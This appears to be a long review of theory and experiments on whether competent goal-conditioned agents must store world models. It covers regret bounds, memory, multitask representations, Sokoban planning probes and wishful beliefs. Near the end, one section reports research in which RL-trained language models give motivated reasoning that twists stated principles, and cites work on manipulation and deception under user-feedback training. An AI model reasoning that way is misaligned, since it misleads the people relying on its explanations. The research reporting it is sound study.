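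Theorem 3 recovers the probability for one history and one test at a time. Theorem 4 also recovers how the probabilities change as the agent acts and observes, but only in environments where they change linearly. In these environments, each pair of an action and an observation has a fixed matrix B. This matrix converts the probabilities of a few core tests into the probabilities of making that observation after that action and then passing each core test. To find B, the observer estimates the core probabilities for several histories, collects them in a matrix S and the converted probabilities in a matrix Y, and solves Y = BS.

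The guarantee requires very low regret. Suppose there are five core tests, four actions and ten observations. Suppose also that the observer has found five histories, each of which makes a different core test certain to succeed and the other four certain to fail. Even with unlimited tickets, the guarantee takes effect only when average regret is below about 0.00012. Nayebi suggests that Theorem 4 suits restricted settings that people can reset, and that Theorem 3 suits more open-ended ones.

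### The cost of confusing two histories

Suppose the robot passes the warning light, which still works, and then stops at a corner where it can see neither the light nor the bridge. The chance that the bridge is down is 0.25 if the light was flashing and 0.75 if it was dark. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both. If it always bets "down", its regret is zero after a dark light and two-thirds after a flashing one. If it flips a coin, its regret is one-third in each case. Its average regret over the two cases is one-third however it bets.

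Nayebi's Theorem 5 generalises this argument. It considers pairs of histories that end with the same observation, each pair together with a randomly chosen test. Let q be the share of these cases in which the agent's memory is the same for both histories but the test calls for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ. Average regret is then at least

q × c(γ)/2, where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

For a margin of 0.25, c(γ) is two-thirds. If the agent confuses 30 per cent of cases in this way, its regret is at least 0.3 × 2/3 ÷ 2, or 0.1. An agent with an average regret of 0.02 can therefore confuse at most 6 per cent of cases.

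Nayebi's theorem doesn't assume that the agent plays perfectly or has the smallest possible memory, as Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem does. But it guarantees less, because it shows only that memory must keep distinctions that reverse a confident bet. At even odds, a robot that confuses a probability of 0.6 with one of 0.9 loses nothing, since it should bet the same way in both cases. It would lose something if it could take a ticket worth 0.75 instead, since the ticket is better than the bet at 0.6 but worse at 0.9.

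Nayebi derives corollaries about modularity and about when two agents' memories must match. Another corollary is that a competent agent's memory must distinguish hidden regimes, such as a busy season and a quiet one on the river, if they call for opposite confident bets on the same test.

### Environments that demand different actions

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion for ordinary goals instead of bets. Their agent must perform well in several environments. It sees its current state, such as its position, but isn't told which environment it is in. Richens and Everitt's theorem on distribution shifts, by contrast, assumes that the agent receives a description of each shift.

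Suppose two towns have identical market squares, but the quick way to the station is left in one and right in the other. Their Theorem 1 applies to such a pair if two conditions hold for some goal. First, any policy close enough to optimal must be likely to pass through the shared state, here the square, in both environments. Second, no action can be good there in both environments, and each good action must be better than every other action by at least a fixed gap in value.

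An agent that is close enough to optimal for every goal in every environment must then have a different distribution of memories in each town when it reaches that state. Its policy depends only on its memory and its goal, so if the distributions were the same, it would turn left equally often in both towns. But it has to turn left most of the time in one town and right most of the time in the other.

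The theorem also gives the size of the difference. Suppose the robot always reaches the square after five steps, the discount factor is 0.99, the gap in value is 0.5, and the robot's total value is within 0.05 of the best possible. The robot must then choose correctly at least about 89 per cent of the time in each town. An observer who initially thought the two towns equally likely could identify the town at least that often by reading the robot's memory.

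If one action were good enough in both towns, the robot's memory would not need to distinguish between them. The theorem also compares the agent with the best policy for each town, which is in effect chosen with the town already known. The agent can do nearly as well only if something, such as a sign on the way in, reveals the town before it has to choose.

### Decoding the dynamics from memory

The robot's memory can record which town the robot is in without holding anything else about that town. A single bit is enough to choose between left and right, and that bit contains no information about the ferry. To decode the transition probabilities, Yamin and colleagues also assume that memory is "value-sufficient", meaning that it is enough to estimate the best achievable value of every action for an extra set of probe goals. These goals test what happens at the next step. If a probe goal gives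 a reward of 1 for reaching the station at the next step and 0 otherwise, an action's value is its chance of getting there.

Their Theorem 2 states that, if memory determines these values to within 0.03 and the probe goals match the tests of interest exactly, some decoder can recover the result of every such test to within 0.06. Value-sufficiency is an additional requirement, because competence at the original goals doesn't imply it.

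The theorem also establishes less than its description as a decoder of dynamics may suggest. In the proof, the decoder finds a history that leads to each memory state and copies the true transition probabilities from there. A memory that held only the name of the town and the robot's position would be enough, because the decoder would supply everything else. By contrast, Richens and colleagues' procedure takes all such facts from the agent's policy.

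### The ForkWorld experiment

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and one going down. The agent must reach the end of a specified arm. The "up" and "down" actions work as expected in the normal version and are reversed in the swapped version. The agent has to find out which version it is in by moving.

An agent that always makes the same move at the fork for a given goal can succeed in only one version, so its success rate can't exceed 0.50. The researchers trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 episodes each and averaged the results over eight runs. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the version from each agent's internal activity at the fork, and a small network to predict the next position from that activity and the chosen action. For comparison, they measured the error from always predicting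 the most common next position.

| Agent | Success rate | Version read correctly on later visits | Prediction error at the fork | Error from the most common position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last three positions and the actions between them | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent memory of positions | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent memory of positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
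| Told the version, no memory | 1.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Told the version, recurrent memory | 0.78 | – | 0.00 | 0.52 |

On the first visit to the fork, the classifier was right only 48 per cent of the time for all four agents that were not told the version, because nothing in the corridor reveals it. After an agent with memory had tried an arm and come back, the classifier could almost always identify the version.

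These results show that the agents store a hidden fact that affects their choices. The success rates are harder to interpret. The agent without memory scored well below 0.50 because it often hesitated at the fork or went back down the corridor, behavior the researchers attribute to conflicting training signals. Even the recurrent agent that was told the version reached only 0.78, so the other recurrent agents probably failed more because they were hard to train than because they didn't know the version.

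ForkWorld also doesn't satisfy all the premises of Theorem 1. An agent that takes the shortest route to the fork has seen the same things in both versions, so its memory can't differ between them when it first has to choose. By the theorem's reasoning, no agent without the label can be as close to optimal as the theorem requires. The separation the researchers found came on later visits, after the agent had taken a small loss to learn which version it was in.

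The prediction results are modest evidence for a decodable model. Memory reduced the error by up to 63 per cent, but the network that made the predictions could learn the grid's layout during its own training, so the agent's memory had to supply only the position and the version.

### Goals about states that the agent cannot see

Cifuentes shows that the original extraction can still work under partial observability if the goals refer to the true hidden states. The error bound for randomised agents is then unchanged, and it still applies only when the regret bound is below one half.

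In the town with two boats, an observer could offer the earlier choice between at most *r* east landings and more than *r*, but count only ten crossings on the first boat. The robot can't tell which boat it is on, but the goal has no deadline, so after its first turn it can wander at random until it has boarded the first boat ten times. Each of those crossings has a 0.5 chance of ending at the east quay. Random wandering gives the robot the best possible chance of achieving either option, so only its first turn matters, and choosing well on that turn requires knowing the odds for the first boat.

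The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. The agent would be hard to train, because someone who could see the hidden states would have to score its attempts.

If the goals refer only to observations and every state looks the same, the best policy does not depend on the transition probabilities, so an observer can recover nothing about those probabilities from the policy. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases. The guarantee might fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long, because random wandering would no longer be the best strategy.

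### What memory can discard

Together, these results imply that a competent agent's memory must keep the distinctions that matter to at least one goal in the set, but may discard the rest. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) gives an exact criterion for a single query: a group of histories can share one memory state, with a loss of at most ε, if and only if a single action is within ε of the best for all of them, regardless of how similar the histories look.

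Comparing histories two at a time is not enough to apply this criterion. Suppose the robot has heard one of three traffic reports. Routes A and B are open under the first, B and C under the second, and A and C under the third. Any two reports have an open route in common, so the robot could safely treat them as the same if they were the only possibilities. But no route is open under all three, so it can't treat all three as the same.

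An agent may also remember more than it needs. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an example with two independent coin flips, where the only future task is to predict the first. A memory that holds a noisy record of the first flip and an exact record of the second performs just as well as one that holds only the noisy record, so the full bit used to record the second flip doesn't help with any possible task. We can't tell from performance on the task whether an agent carries such a bit.

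Forgetting is a more serious limit on goal-independence in content than a gap in what the agent has learned about how the town works. A robot that remembers only whether the warning light was flashing can still run errands across the river. But if someone then asks it to return to the blue van it passed on the way, it can't work out where the van was, even if it knows every street in town. Adding errands about vans to its training would give it a reason to remember vans it passes later, but wouldn't recover the location of this one.

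## Whether the shared knowledge is stored as one reusable part

A delivery robot can satisfy the theorems on goals with a separate policy for each goal, even if no two policies share an entry. Richens and colleagues call learning a competent goal-conditioned policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, and this equivalence holds whether the agent stores a fact once or many times.

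Competence therefore gives no reason to expect one reusable part, though other factors might, such as limited storage, the way training works or a designer's choice.

### When one model is smaller than many policies

In an environment with 20 states and five actions, a transition table has 2,000 entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state (20 × 5 × 20). A simple policy table lists one action for each state, so it has 20 entries. A hundred policy tables have 2,000 entries in total, so beyond about 100 goals, one shared model takes less storage than a separate policy table for each goal.

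The break-even point depends on the environment. With N states and A actions, it is N × A goals, so an environment with 1,000 states and five actions would need 5,000 goals. But a street corner leads to only a few other corners, and a model can leave out the impossible moves. If every move in a town has only one possible outcome, the model needs to store just one next corner for each corner and action. With five actions, the model is then the size of five policies, however large the town is.

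Counting entries also treats a probability as taking no more space to store than an action. Storing a choice among five actions takes about 2.3 bits. If each probability takes eight bits, the 1,900 independent probabilities in the 20-state environment take as much space as about 330 policies.

Choosing actions with a model also requires planning, which takes computation. In the 20-state environment, one round of Bellman updates takes 2,000 multiplications. With a discount factor of 0.9, reducing the initial error to a hundredth of its size takes 44 rounds, or 88,000 multiplications, whereas a policy table needs one look-up per move. A robot that runs the same few errands all day can avoid repeating this computation by saving the finished routes, but it then stores policy tables as well as the model.

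Storing a separate policy for each goal takes more space when the goals require memory. When the robot must fetch a key, open the depot and carry a crate to the station, which way it should turn at a corner depends on which steps it has completed, so the policy may need 60 entries instead of 20. The number of possible goals is a bigger problem. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, even a single sub-goal can be any set of state-action pairs, and 100 pairs form about 10³⁰ sets. No machine could store a table for each set, so an agent that is competent at all these goals must compute its actions from something smaller.

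That smaller thing could be a set of policies instead of a transition model. Twenty policies, one for reaching each state, take 400 entries, a fifth of the transition table. The robot can visit any states in any order by using these policies one after another, and it will always succeed eventually because these goals have no deadline. It would still need the ferry's odds to choose between "at most *r*" and "more than *r*" landings. But for the errands people usually have in mind, saving space favours sharing policies at least as much as sharing a model.

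### Modular information without separate parts

Nayebi derives two corollaries that appear to bear directly on storage. Corollary 3 concerns "informational modularity". It assumes that an agent's tests fall into separate blocks, such as tests about the bridge and tests about the ferry. Nayebi's memory theorem limits how often an agent's memory can be the same for two histories that call for opposite confident bets. Corollary 3 applies this limit within each block, where the share of confused cases is at most

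2δ̄ / (p × c(γ)).

Here p is the share of all tests that belong to the block, δ̄ is the average regret, and c(γ) is the margin term, both as in the memory theorem. With an average regret of 0.02 and a margin of 0.25, at most 12 per cent of the cases can be confused in a block that contains half of the tests. For a block with 5 per cent of the tests, the formula gives 120 per cent, so it sets no real limit.

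A competent agent must therefore remember what matters to every sizeable block, but it doesn't need a separate place for each. Suppose the robot must remember whether the bridge is up or down and whether the ferry at the dock is red or blue. It could use two switches, one for each fact, or a dial with four positions, one for each combination, arranged in any order. Both memories keep every distinction and so satisfy the corollary, but no part of the dial records the bridge alone.

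Corollary 5 gives conditions under which two agents that face the same tests have memories that can be translated into each other. Each history has a list recording whether the right bet on each test is a confident yes, a confident no or too close to call. The translation is possible if both agents' regret approaches zero, neither agent's memory separates histories with identical lists, and any two different lists have opposite confident bets on at least one test.

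The translation in the corollary may be any one-to-one relabelling, so the two switches and the dial count as the same memory even though they store information differently. The corollary also requires both agents to face the same tests, so it can't show that agents with different goals end up with the same knowledge.

In the discussion, Nayebi goes further and expects "modular specialization" to appear across architectures as AI systems become more capable. That may be right, but Corollary 3 supports it only as a claim about information, not about how that information is stored.

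### Representations that many tasks can use

Experiments on trained networks are more informative about storage. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied when a network's internal activity becomes "abstract", meaning that a rule learned in one situation carries over to others. In their example, if a network learns a rule for separating red berries from blue ones using berries of one shape, the rule should also work on berries of another shape.

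Each stimulus had five hidden variables. One network scrambled them into a code with an effective dimension of about 190. A second network learned multiple yes-or-no tasks from this code. Each task divided the space of hidden variables with a random flat boundary. Johnston and Fusi then trained a simple decoder on the second network's activity for half of the space and tested it on the other half.

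A network trained on one task kept little besides the answer to that task. As the number of tasks rose above the number of variables, which was five, the variables could be decoded from the network's activity. With eight tasks, decoders answered new yes-or-no questions correctly more than 90 per cent of the time in the half of the space they had not been trained on. With nine, decoders for the variables' numerical values explained over 80 per cent of the variation there. New tasks were also almost as easy to learn from the network's activity as from the five variables themselves. Reinforcement learning gave similar results with about ten tasks, although it learned the tasks less reliably.

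The tasks needed a common structure, as the goals did in simulated evolution. In another version, Johnston and Fusi cut the space into a grid and labelled the cells at random for each task, so the answers to different tasks were almost unrelated. Training on these tasks alone did not produce abstract representations. But when the researchers mixed 15 of the original tasks with more than 45 grid tasks, the representations remained strongly abstract.

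Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved a related result for an agent that gathers noisy evidence about a hidden point. Each task requires the agent to give the correct probability that the point lies on a particular side of a boundary. If there are at least as many tasks as dimensions, and the boundaries together cover every direction, these probabilities determine the agent's best estimate of where the point is.

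The proof is like locating a point on a map from its distances to known lines. Suppose the point has two coordinates and the agent's estimate of each has a standard error of 0.1. If the agent gives a probability of 0.84 that the first coordinate is above zero, its estimate must be one standard error above zero, or 0.1. A probability of 0.98 for the second coordinate means that estimate is about 0.2. Without noise, both probabilities would be 1, so they would show only which quarter of the map contains the point.

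This calculation starts from the agent's outputs, so by itself it is another result about what information the agent has. Vafidis and colleagues add that with the usual S-shaped output function, a linear decoder can read the estimate from internal activity. In recurrent networks with two hidden variables, they trained a decoder on three quarters of the space and tested it on the remaining quarter. It explained 96 per cent of the variation there, compared with 97 per cent for a decoder trained on the whole space. GPT-2-type transformers did almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as variables.

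In both studies, however, the network performs every task on every stimulus, so it has to keep every variable that any task needs. A goal-conditioned policy can discard whatever its current goal doesn't require. When Johnston and Fusi gave feedback on only one task per stimulus, the network needed 11 tasks to pass the first threshold and 14 to pass the second, but it still had an output for every task. Vafidis and colleagues argue that the tasks must constrain the representation simultaneously, which is why networks that perform one task at a time often fail to separate the variables.

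An abstract representation also does not have to occupy a distinct part of the network. Johnston and Fusi stress that each unit may respond to a mixture of all the variables. These variables describe only the present stimulus, whereas a world model must also predict what an action would change.

### Computations that 15 tasks share

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) used a set-up closer to a goal-conditioned policy. They trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks, and an input identified the current task throughout each trial. In a typical task, the network received a direction on a circle as input and had to respond in the same or the opposite direction, either at once or after a delay.

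The networks reused what Driscoll and colleagues call dynamical motifs, patterns of activity that carry out a particular computation. For example, when a network stored a direction, its activity settled at the point on a ring that corresponded to that direction. The network used the same ring for tasks that required a response in the stored direction and for tasks that required the opposite response.

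Silencing groups of units showed that several tasks depended on the same part. Silencing one group impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. Silencing another impaired tasks that required the opposite direction but left the "same direction" tasks almost unaffected. This method is close to the practical test for storage, except that it disables a part instead of changing a fact.

The shared parts also helped networks learn new tasks. The researchers trained networks on just two tasks, one that required responding in the opposite direction and one that required memory. They then froze everything except the connections from a new task input, and trained those on a task that required both. These networks learned it about as quickly as networks that had first trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to respond in the opposite direction took much longer.

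Driscoll and colleagues found that networks still shared motifs when they were nearly ten times as large and had no noise. This suggests that sharing isn't only a way to save space, which would predict less sharing in networks with space to spare. The researchers suspect that sharing comes from the structure of the tasks, perhaps with some contribution from gradient descent.

This is the best evidence here that training on many goals can produce reusable parts. But the parts perform operations such as remembering a direction or sorting it into a category. The networks' responses never affected what they saw next, so the tasks had no model of the consequences of actions to share.

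### A network that learned addition twice

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add the numbers in each of two pairs of two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The operation was the same for both pairs, but each pair had its own inputs and outputs. A network could save many connections by learning to add once and sending both pairs through the same part. The trained networks failed to reuse knowledge in this way.

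To find out whether it did, the researchers froze the trained network and searched for a small set of connections that was sufficient for the first sum. They then removed this set and tested both sums. The LSTMs in the results are a type of recurrent network:

| Network | Accuracy on first sum | Accuracy on second sum |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM, both pairs shown together | 2% | 100% |
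| LSTM, one pair shown at a time | 4% | 96% |

The network learned addition twice, once for each sum, in almost separate sets of connections. If it had used one adder for both sums, removing that adder would have ruined both. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sending data to a shared part is hard to learn because the same connections must both route the data and transform them.

In another experiment, networks had to add or multiply numbers using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The two operations shared more connections in the first and last layers than in the layers between. The researchers conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

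This may partly reconcile the result with that of Driscoll and colleagues, whose 15 tasks all used the same outputs and largely the same inputs. A delivery robot's errands likewise all use the same cameras and wheels. A robot that also answered written questions about the town might well store the same street twice, once for driving and once for answering, although the addition experiment is too simple to establish this.

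### Accurate orbits without one law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained model reuses what it has learned when given a new task. They gave the model a little data about the new task and examined its predictions for the rest. If the model had learned the underlying state of the world, its predictions should depend on that state.

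They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the planet's mass and the sun's, divided by the square of the distance between them.

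The retrained model predicted forces poorly. The researchers applied it to five random samples of solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each. They found five different formulas, none close to Newton's law, and three did not include distance. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

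A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so that second model, trained on positions, had little opportunity to learn the mass, even though the force depends on it. This could explain errors in the size of the force. It is a less convincing explanation for formulas that omit distance, because the model could work out distance from the positions.

A simpler test used a world with five positions in a row. Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of moves (left, right or stay) to predict the next move, and the models' top predictions were always legal. They then trained the models further on small new tasks that depended only on the current position, and measured how consistently each model gave the same answer for different lists of moves that ended in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM scored 0.78. Scores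 were higher in worlds with fewer positions.

The models seemed to group situations by which moves were legal next. In the row of five, the three middle positions allow the same moves, so a model can merge them and still predict the next legal moves correctly. In the board game Othello, models that Vafa and colleagues retrained to reconstruct the board often produced the wrong board, but one with the correct set of legal moves. Value-equivalent models can lose information in a similar way, because they need to preserve only what their training objective uses.

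All these models began with a single objective, predicting the next item in a sequence. Johnston and Fusi's networks also kept little that was useful for other purposes when they were trained on only one task. The findings are therefore compatible with the idea that varied goals encourage reuse, but Vafa and colleagues did not test this idea by training models on several objectives from the start.

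### Planning in an agent trained without a model

An agent that plans must use some knowledge of what its actions do, so one way to look for a stored model in an agent is to look for a planner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level impossible to solve. The agent, a recurrent network, ran three rounds of computation before each move. Its designers gave it no component for predicting the next state.

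Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes given the agent's internal activity did much better than probes given the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a blocked route. The predictions improved when the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting.

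To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the internal activity so that it marked the short route as unused and the start of the long route as used. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Success rates depended on which of the network's three layers they altered:

| Plan altered | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors |
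|---|---|---|
| Where the agent walks | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Where the agent pushes a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The results for random vectors varied widely, but the difference is large enough to show that the plans influence behaviour.

A left-pointing arrow in one of these plans is both a prediction that a box will move left and part of what makes the agent push it left. In this way it resembles the nectar mark on the bee's map that Millikan describes. A new goal would require different arrows, so the plan is not a goal-independent model of the puzzle, although the mechanism that extends the plan from one square to the next might be.

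In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined those connections in a similar Sokoban network. They found that the connections encode how each action changes position, and they describe this as part of a learned transition model. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same connections at every square, storing the effect of a move once and reusing it across the board. This reuse comes from the designers' choice of architecture, but the network learned the effects of moves during training, even though the training objective did not include predicting the next state.

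This experiment comes closer than the others to showing a stored, reusable part of a world model. The same connections are used across levels with targets in different places, but the task is always to put boxes on targets. One could test whether the connections are reusable across goals by keeping them fixed and giving the network a different task, such as gathering the boxes in a corner. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether agents with a more general design would learn to plan in other kinds of environment.

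### Designs that separate dynamics from reward

A designer can build in some of the separation between knowledge and goals instead of relying on training to produce it. The most direct way is to combine an explicit dynamics model with a planner. Successor features and forward-backward representations also keep information about the future separate from the reward, which lets an agent respond to a new reward without planning step by step.

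Successor features start from a list of features that rewards may depend on. For each route it knows, the delivery robot learns the expected total of each feature, with later amounts usually discounted. Say the bridge route involves one delivery, 2 kilometres of driving and 6 minutes of waiting, while the ring road involves one delivery, 5 kilometres and no waiting. An errand is then a set of weights on these features. If the weights are 10 per delivery, −0.5 per kilometre and −0.1 per minute of waiting, the bridge route scores 8.4 and the ring road 7.5. If the parcel is ice cream and the weight on waiting is −0.5 per minute, the bridge route's score falls to 6, and the robot can switch to the ring road without learning anything new about the town.

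The method handles only rewards that are weighted sums of the listed features. Its totals also depend on both the route and the town. If the keeper starts raising the bridge more often, the expected waiting time changes for every stored route that crosses it, from every corner along the way. The robot must correct all those totals, whereas a robot with a transition model would correct one probability. Successor features therefore separate dynamics from reward but leave dynamics mixed with policy.

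Forward-backward representations remove the need for a list of features. They approximate how often, with later visits discounted, the robot will visit state *s'* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The approximation is a product of two learned vectors,

F(*s*, *a*, *z*) · B(*s'*),

where *z* is a code for the policy the robot will follow. To take on a new reward, the robot multiplies each state's reward by that state's B and adds up the results to obtain *z*. It then picks the action with the largest F(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*. This works because an action's value is the sum over all states of expected visits multiplied by reward, and that sum equals F · *z*.

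In an environment with 20 states, vectors of 20 numbers are long enough to represent the visits exactly. Shorter vectors omit some information, and the agent may do badly on rewards that depend on it. The trained vectors are reused across many goals. But like successor features, they represent long-run visits under particular policies, so one change to the bridge affects many of them.

Zhu describes current designs called world-action models, which instead use shared representations, joint training objectives or linked components to combine predicting the world with generating actions. Language models can also learn both abilities from one objective, because the text they learn to predict describes events, actions and consequences. Zhu explains that a policy and a dynamics model are both conditional distributions of one joint distribution over actions and what follows them.

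A joint distribution does not by itself separate facts about the world from the robots' choices. Suppose a network learns from recordings of robots that take the bridge 60 per cent of the time and the ring road 40 per cent, and the bridge can be crossed without waiting with probability 0.8. The joint probabilities are 0.48 for taking the bridge and crossing, 0.12 for taking it and having to wait, and 0.40 for the ring road. On another errand, the robots take the bridge only 20 per cent of the time, so the probabilities are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.80. All three have changed, although the town is the same. A network that stored the bridge's 0.8 separately would need to change only how often the robots choose each route. Training on both errands trains the network to get the 0.8 right on each, but it might learn that number twice, as the double addition experiment illustrates.

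## Whether varied goals remove wishful beliefs

A network that learns the same fact separately for two goals can also err in a different direction each time. A wishful belief is an estimate of an event's probability that rises when the agent wants the event to happen. An agent with such beliefs lacks independence in accuracy, because its errors depend on its goals however it stores the beliefs.

Suppose a ferry has a 0.6 chance of running on time, but a robot that needs it to deliver a parcel acts as if the chance were 0.8. The robot could instead use a carrier whose chance of delivering on time is known. If that chance is 0.75, the robot still waits for the ferry and succeeds 60 per cent of the time instead of 75 per cent, a loss of one fifth. The robot still makes the better choice if the carrier's chance is 0.5, when it takes the ferry, or 0.9, when it uses the carrier. The bias therefore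 lowers the robot's chance of success only when the carrier's chance lies between the ferry's true chance and the believed one.

If the carriers' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, halving the error cuts the average loss to a quarter, as with the lottery tickets described earlier. The pressure to correct the error therefore weakens faster than the error shrinks, and small wishful errors may last a long time.

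### What a second goal adds

Suppose the robot has a second errand, cleaning the ferry's deck, which it can do only if the ferry doesn't run. The true chance that the ferry doesn't run is 0.4, but a robot that uses one estimate for both errands puts it at 0.2. It therefore overestimates its chance of success with the parcels and underestimates its chance with the cleaning. This estimate is wrong, but it isn't wishful, because the error stays the same when the goal changes. Storing a fact once therefore rules out wishful beliefs about it.

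Varied alternatives matter at least as much as varied goals for removing wishful beliefs. Suppose the ferry has a 0.6 chance of running, and a robot makes a separate estimate for each errand. It could put the chance that the ferry runs at 0.8 when it has a parcel to deliver, and the chance that the ferry doesn't run at 0.6 when it has to clean. These add up to 1.4, but the robot never has to compare them. The first error leads to a worse choice only if another carrier has a chance of delivering between 0.6 and 0.8, and the second only if another cleaning job has a chance of success between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot could therefore train on a thousand goals and keep all its wishful beliefs if no goal came with an alternative in the right range. A robot that only delivered parcels could lose its bias by choosing among enough different carriers.

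### Models biased towards one reward

*Mismatched No More* gives examples of learned models that are biased towards reward. In a grid of 100 squares, random noise pushed the agent to neighbouring squares with equal probability, but the learned model made moves towards the goal more likely. The agent solved the task faster than one that used Q-learning with the correct model. In a simulated pushing task, the puck in the model moved towards the robot arm before the arm touched it. In a running task, the robot in the model was more likely to stay upright after tripping.

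The pushing and running tasks are deterministic, so the method's theory predicts no bias there. The researchers think optimism could still arise because the networks were too limited to represent the dynamics exactly, which made the outcomes look random. They expect this to matter more in the real world, where the dynamics are much more complex than any model.

Optimism can also raise an agent's score. *Optimistic World Models* reports that adding it to DreamerV3 raised the mean score on a set of Atari games from 97 to 153 per cent of human performance. In both projects, the researchers built optimism into the training objective, so their results show that optimising a reward can bias a model, but not that ordinary training does.

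Planning can produce inflated expectations even when the model's errors average zero. Suppose five routes each have a 0.6 chance of success, and a robot estimates their chances as 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7. The robot picks the last route and overestimates its chance of success by 0.1. *Mismatched No More* reports very large value estimates on a drawer-opening task from a method that trained its model only for accuracy, and suggests that the policy was exploiting the model's mistakes. These estimates need not be wishful, since they may be the same whatever the agent wants. But an observer who asked only about the chosen plan could easily confuse this inflation with wishful belief.

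### Motivated reasoning after reinforcement learning

Language models write out some of their reasoning, so researchers can look for signs of bias in it. In motivated reasoning, people stress the reasons for a conclusion they already want and play down the reasons against it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reported a similar pattern in models trained on user feedback, but cautioned that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

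Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied the pattern in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model. One set of 288 questions offered a choice between a safe option with a guaranteed middling outcome and a risky one that might turn out better or worse. They rewarded one copy of the model for recommending the safe option and another for recommending the risky one. They also rewarded a third copy for recommending immediate payoffs, a fourth for recommending delayed ones, and a fifth for complying with harmful requests. They then gave each copy written principles that called for the opposite of what it had learned to do.

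Over ten rounds of training, the models followed these principles less and increasingly twisted them to justify the trained choice. A second language model scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated). When one of the researchers rated 50 examples from one setting, the researcher's score matched the model's exactly in 27 and was within a point in 46. The pattern appeared both in the copy trained to prefer safety and in the one trained to prefer risk, so a general preference for caution or risk can't explain it.

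Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once. In their main prompt, they also asked the model what it believed the right answer was before it worked through the principles, which encourages justification after the fact. A stricter prompt usually produced the same trend, though less smoothly. The most important limitation is that the scores describe how the models argue, not the probability they assign to a gamble paying off. A model might put that probability at 0.6 both before and after training, but argue more forcefully for taking the gamble afterwards. Asking the two copies for their estimates would test for wishful belief more directly.

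*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 16 language models 60 scenarios and asked separately for the probability of a good outcome and of the matching bad one. It describes 14 of the models as optimistic, but its score is the sum of the two answers minus 100. A model that gives success 90 per cent and failure 10 per cent therefore scores zero, even if success is very unlikely. GPT-5.4-mini scored 13 because it gave about 57 per cent to good outcomes and 56 per cent to bad ones. The score measures whether a model's two answers are consistent, not whether they favour good outcomes. The scenarios also concerned other people, so the models had no evident stake in the result.

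### Optimism that comes from training on many goals

Hindsight experience replay, a common method of training on many goals, can create wishful beliefs. When an agent aims for one goal but reaches another, it also learns from the attempt as if it had been aiming for the second goal. This helps when successes are rare, but Blier and Ollivier (2021) proved in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that it can make the agent overestimate its chances of reaching a goal when outcomes are partly random.

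Suppose a ferry lands at one of four quays with equal probability, and a robot makes 400 crossings, aiming for each quay 100 times. On average, 100 of the 400 crossings land at the east quay, including 25 of the 100 aimed there. Hindsight relabelling records each of those 100 landings as a successful attempt to reach the east quay. If the robot learns equally from the 100 original attempts and the 100 relabelled ones, it has 125 successes in 200 attempts and estimates its chance of reaching the east quay at 0.625, when the true chance is 0.25.

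The robot's estimate for each quay rises when that quay is the goal. It makes this error for every quay, and adding more goals just repeats it. Its four estimates therefore add up to 2.5, which is impossible for a single set of probabilities.

Blier and Ollivier's proof uses an environment with an added action that sends the agent to a random state and leaves it there. Hindsight replay overestimates the value of this action for every goal, and in their experiment the agent learned to always choose it. They also proved that hindsight replay is unbiased in deterministic environments where the agent can reach every goal from every state. *USHER* (2022) corrects the bias by reweighting the data and reports higher success rates in a range of environments with random outcomes.

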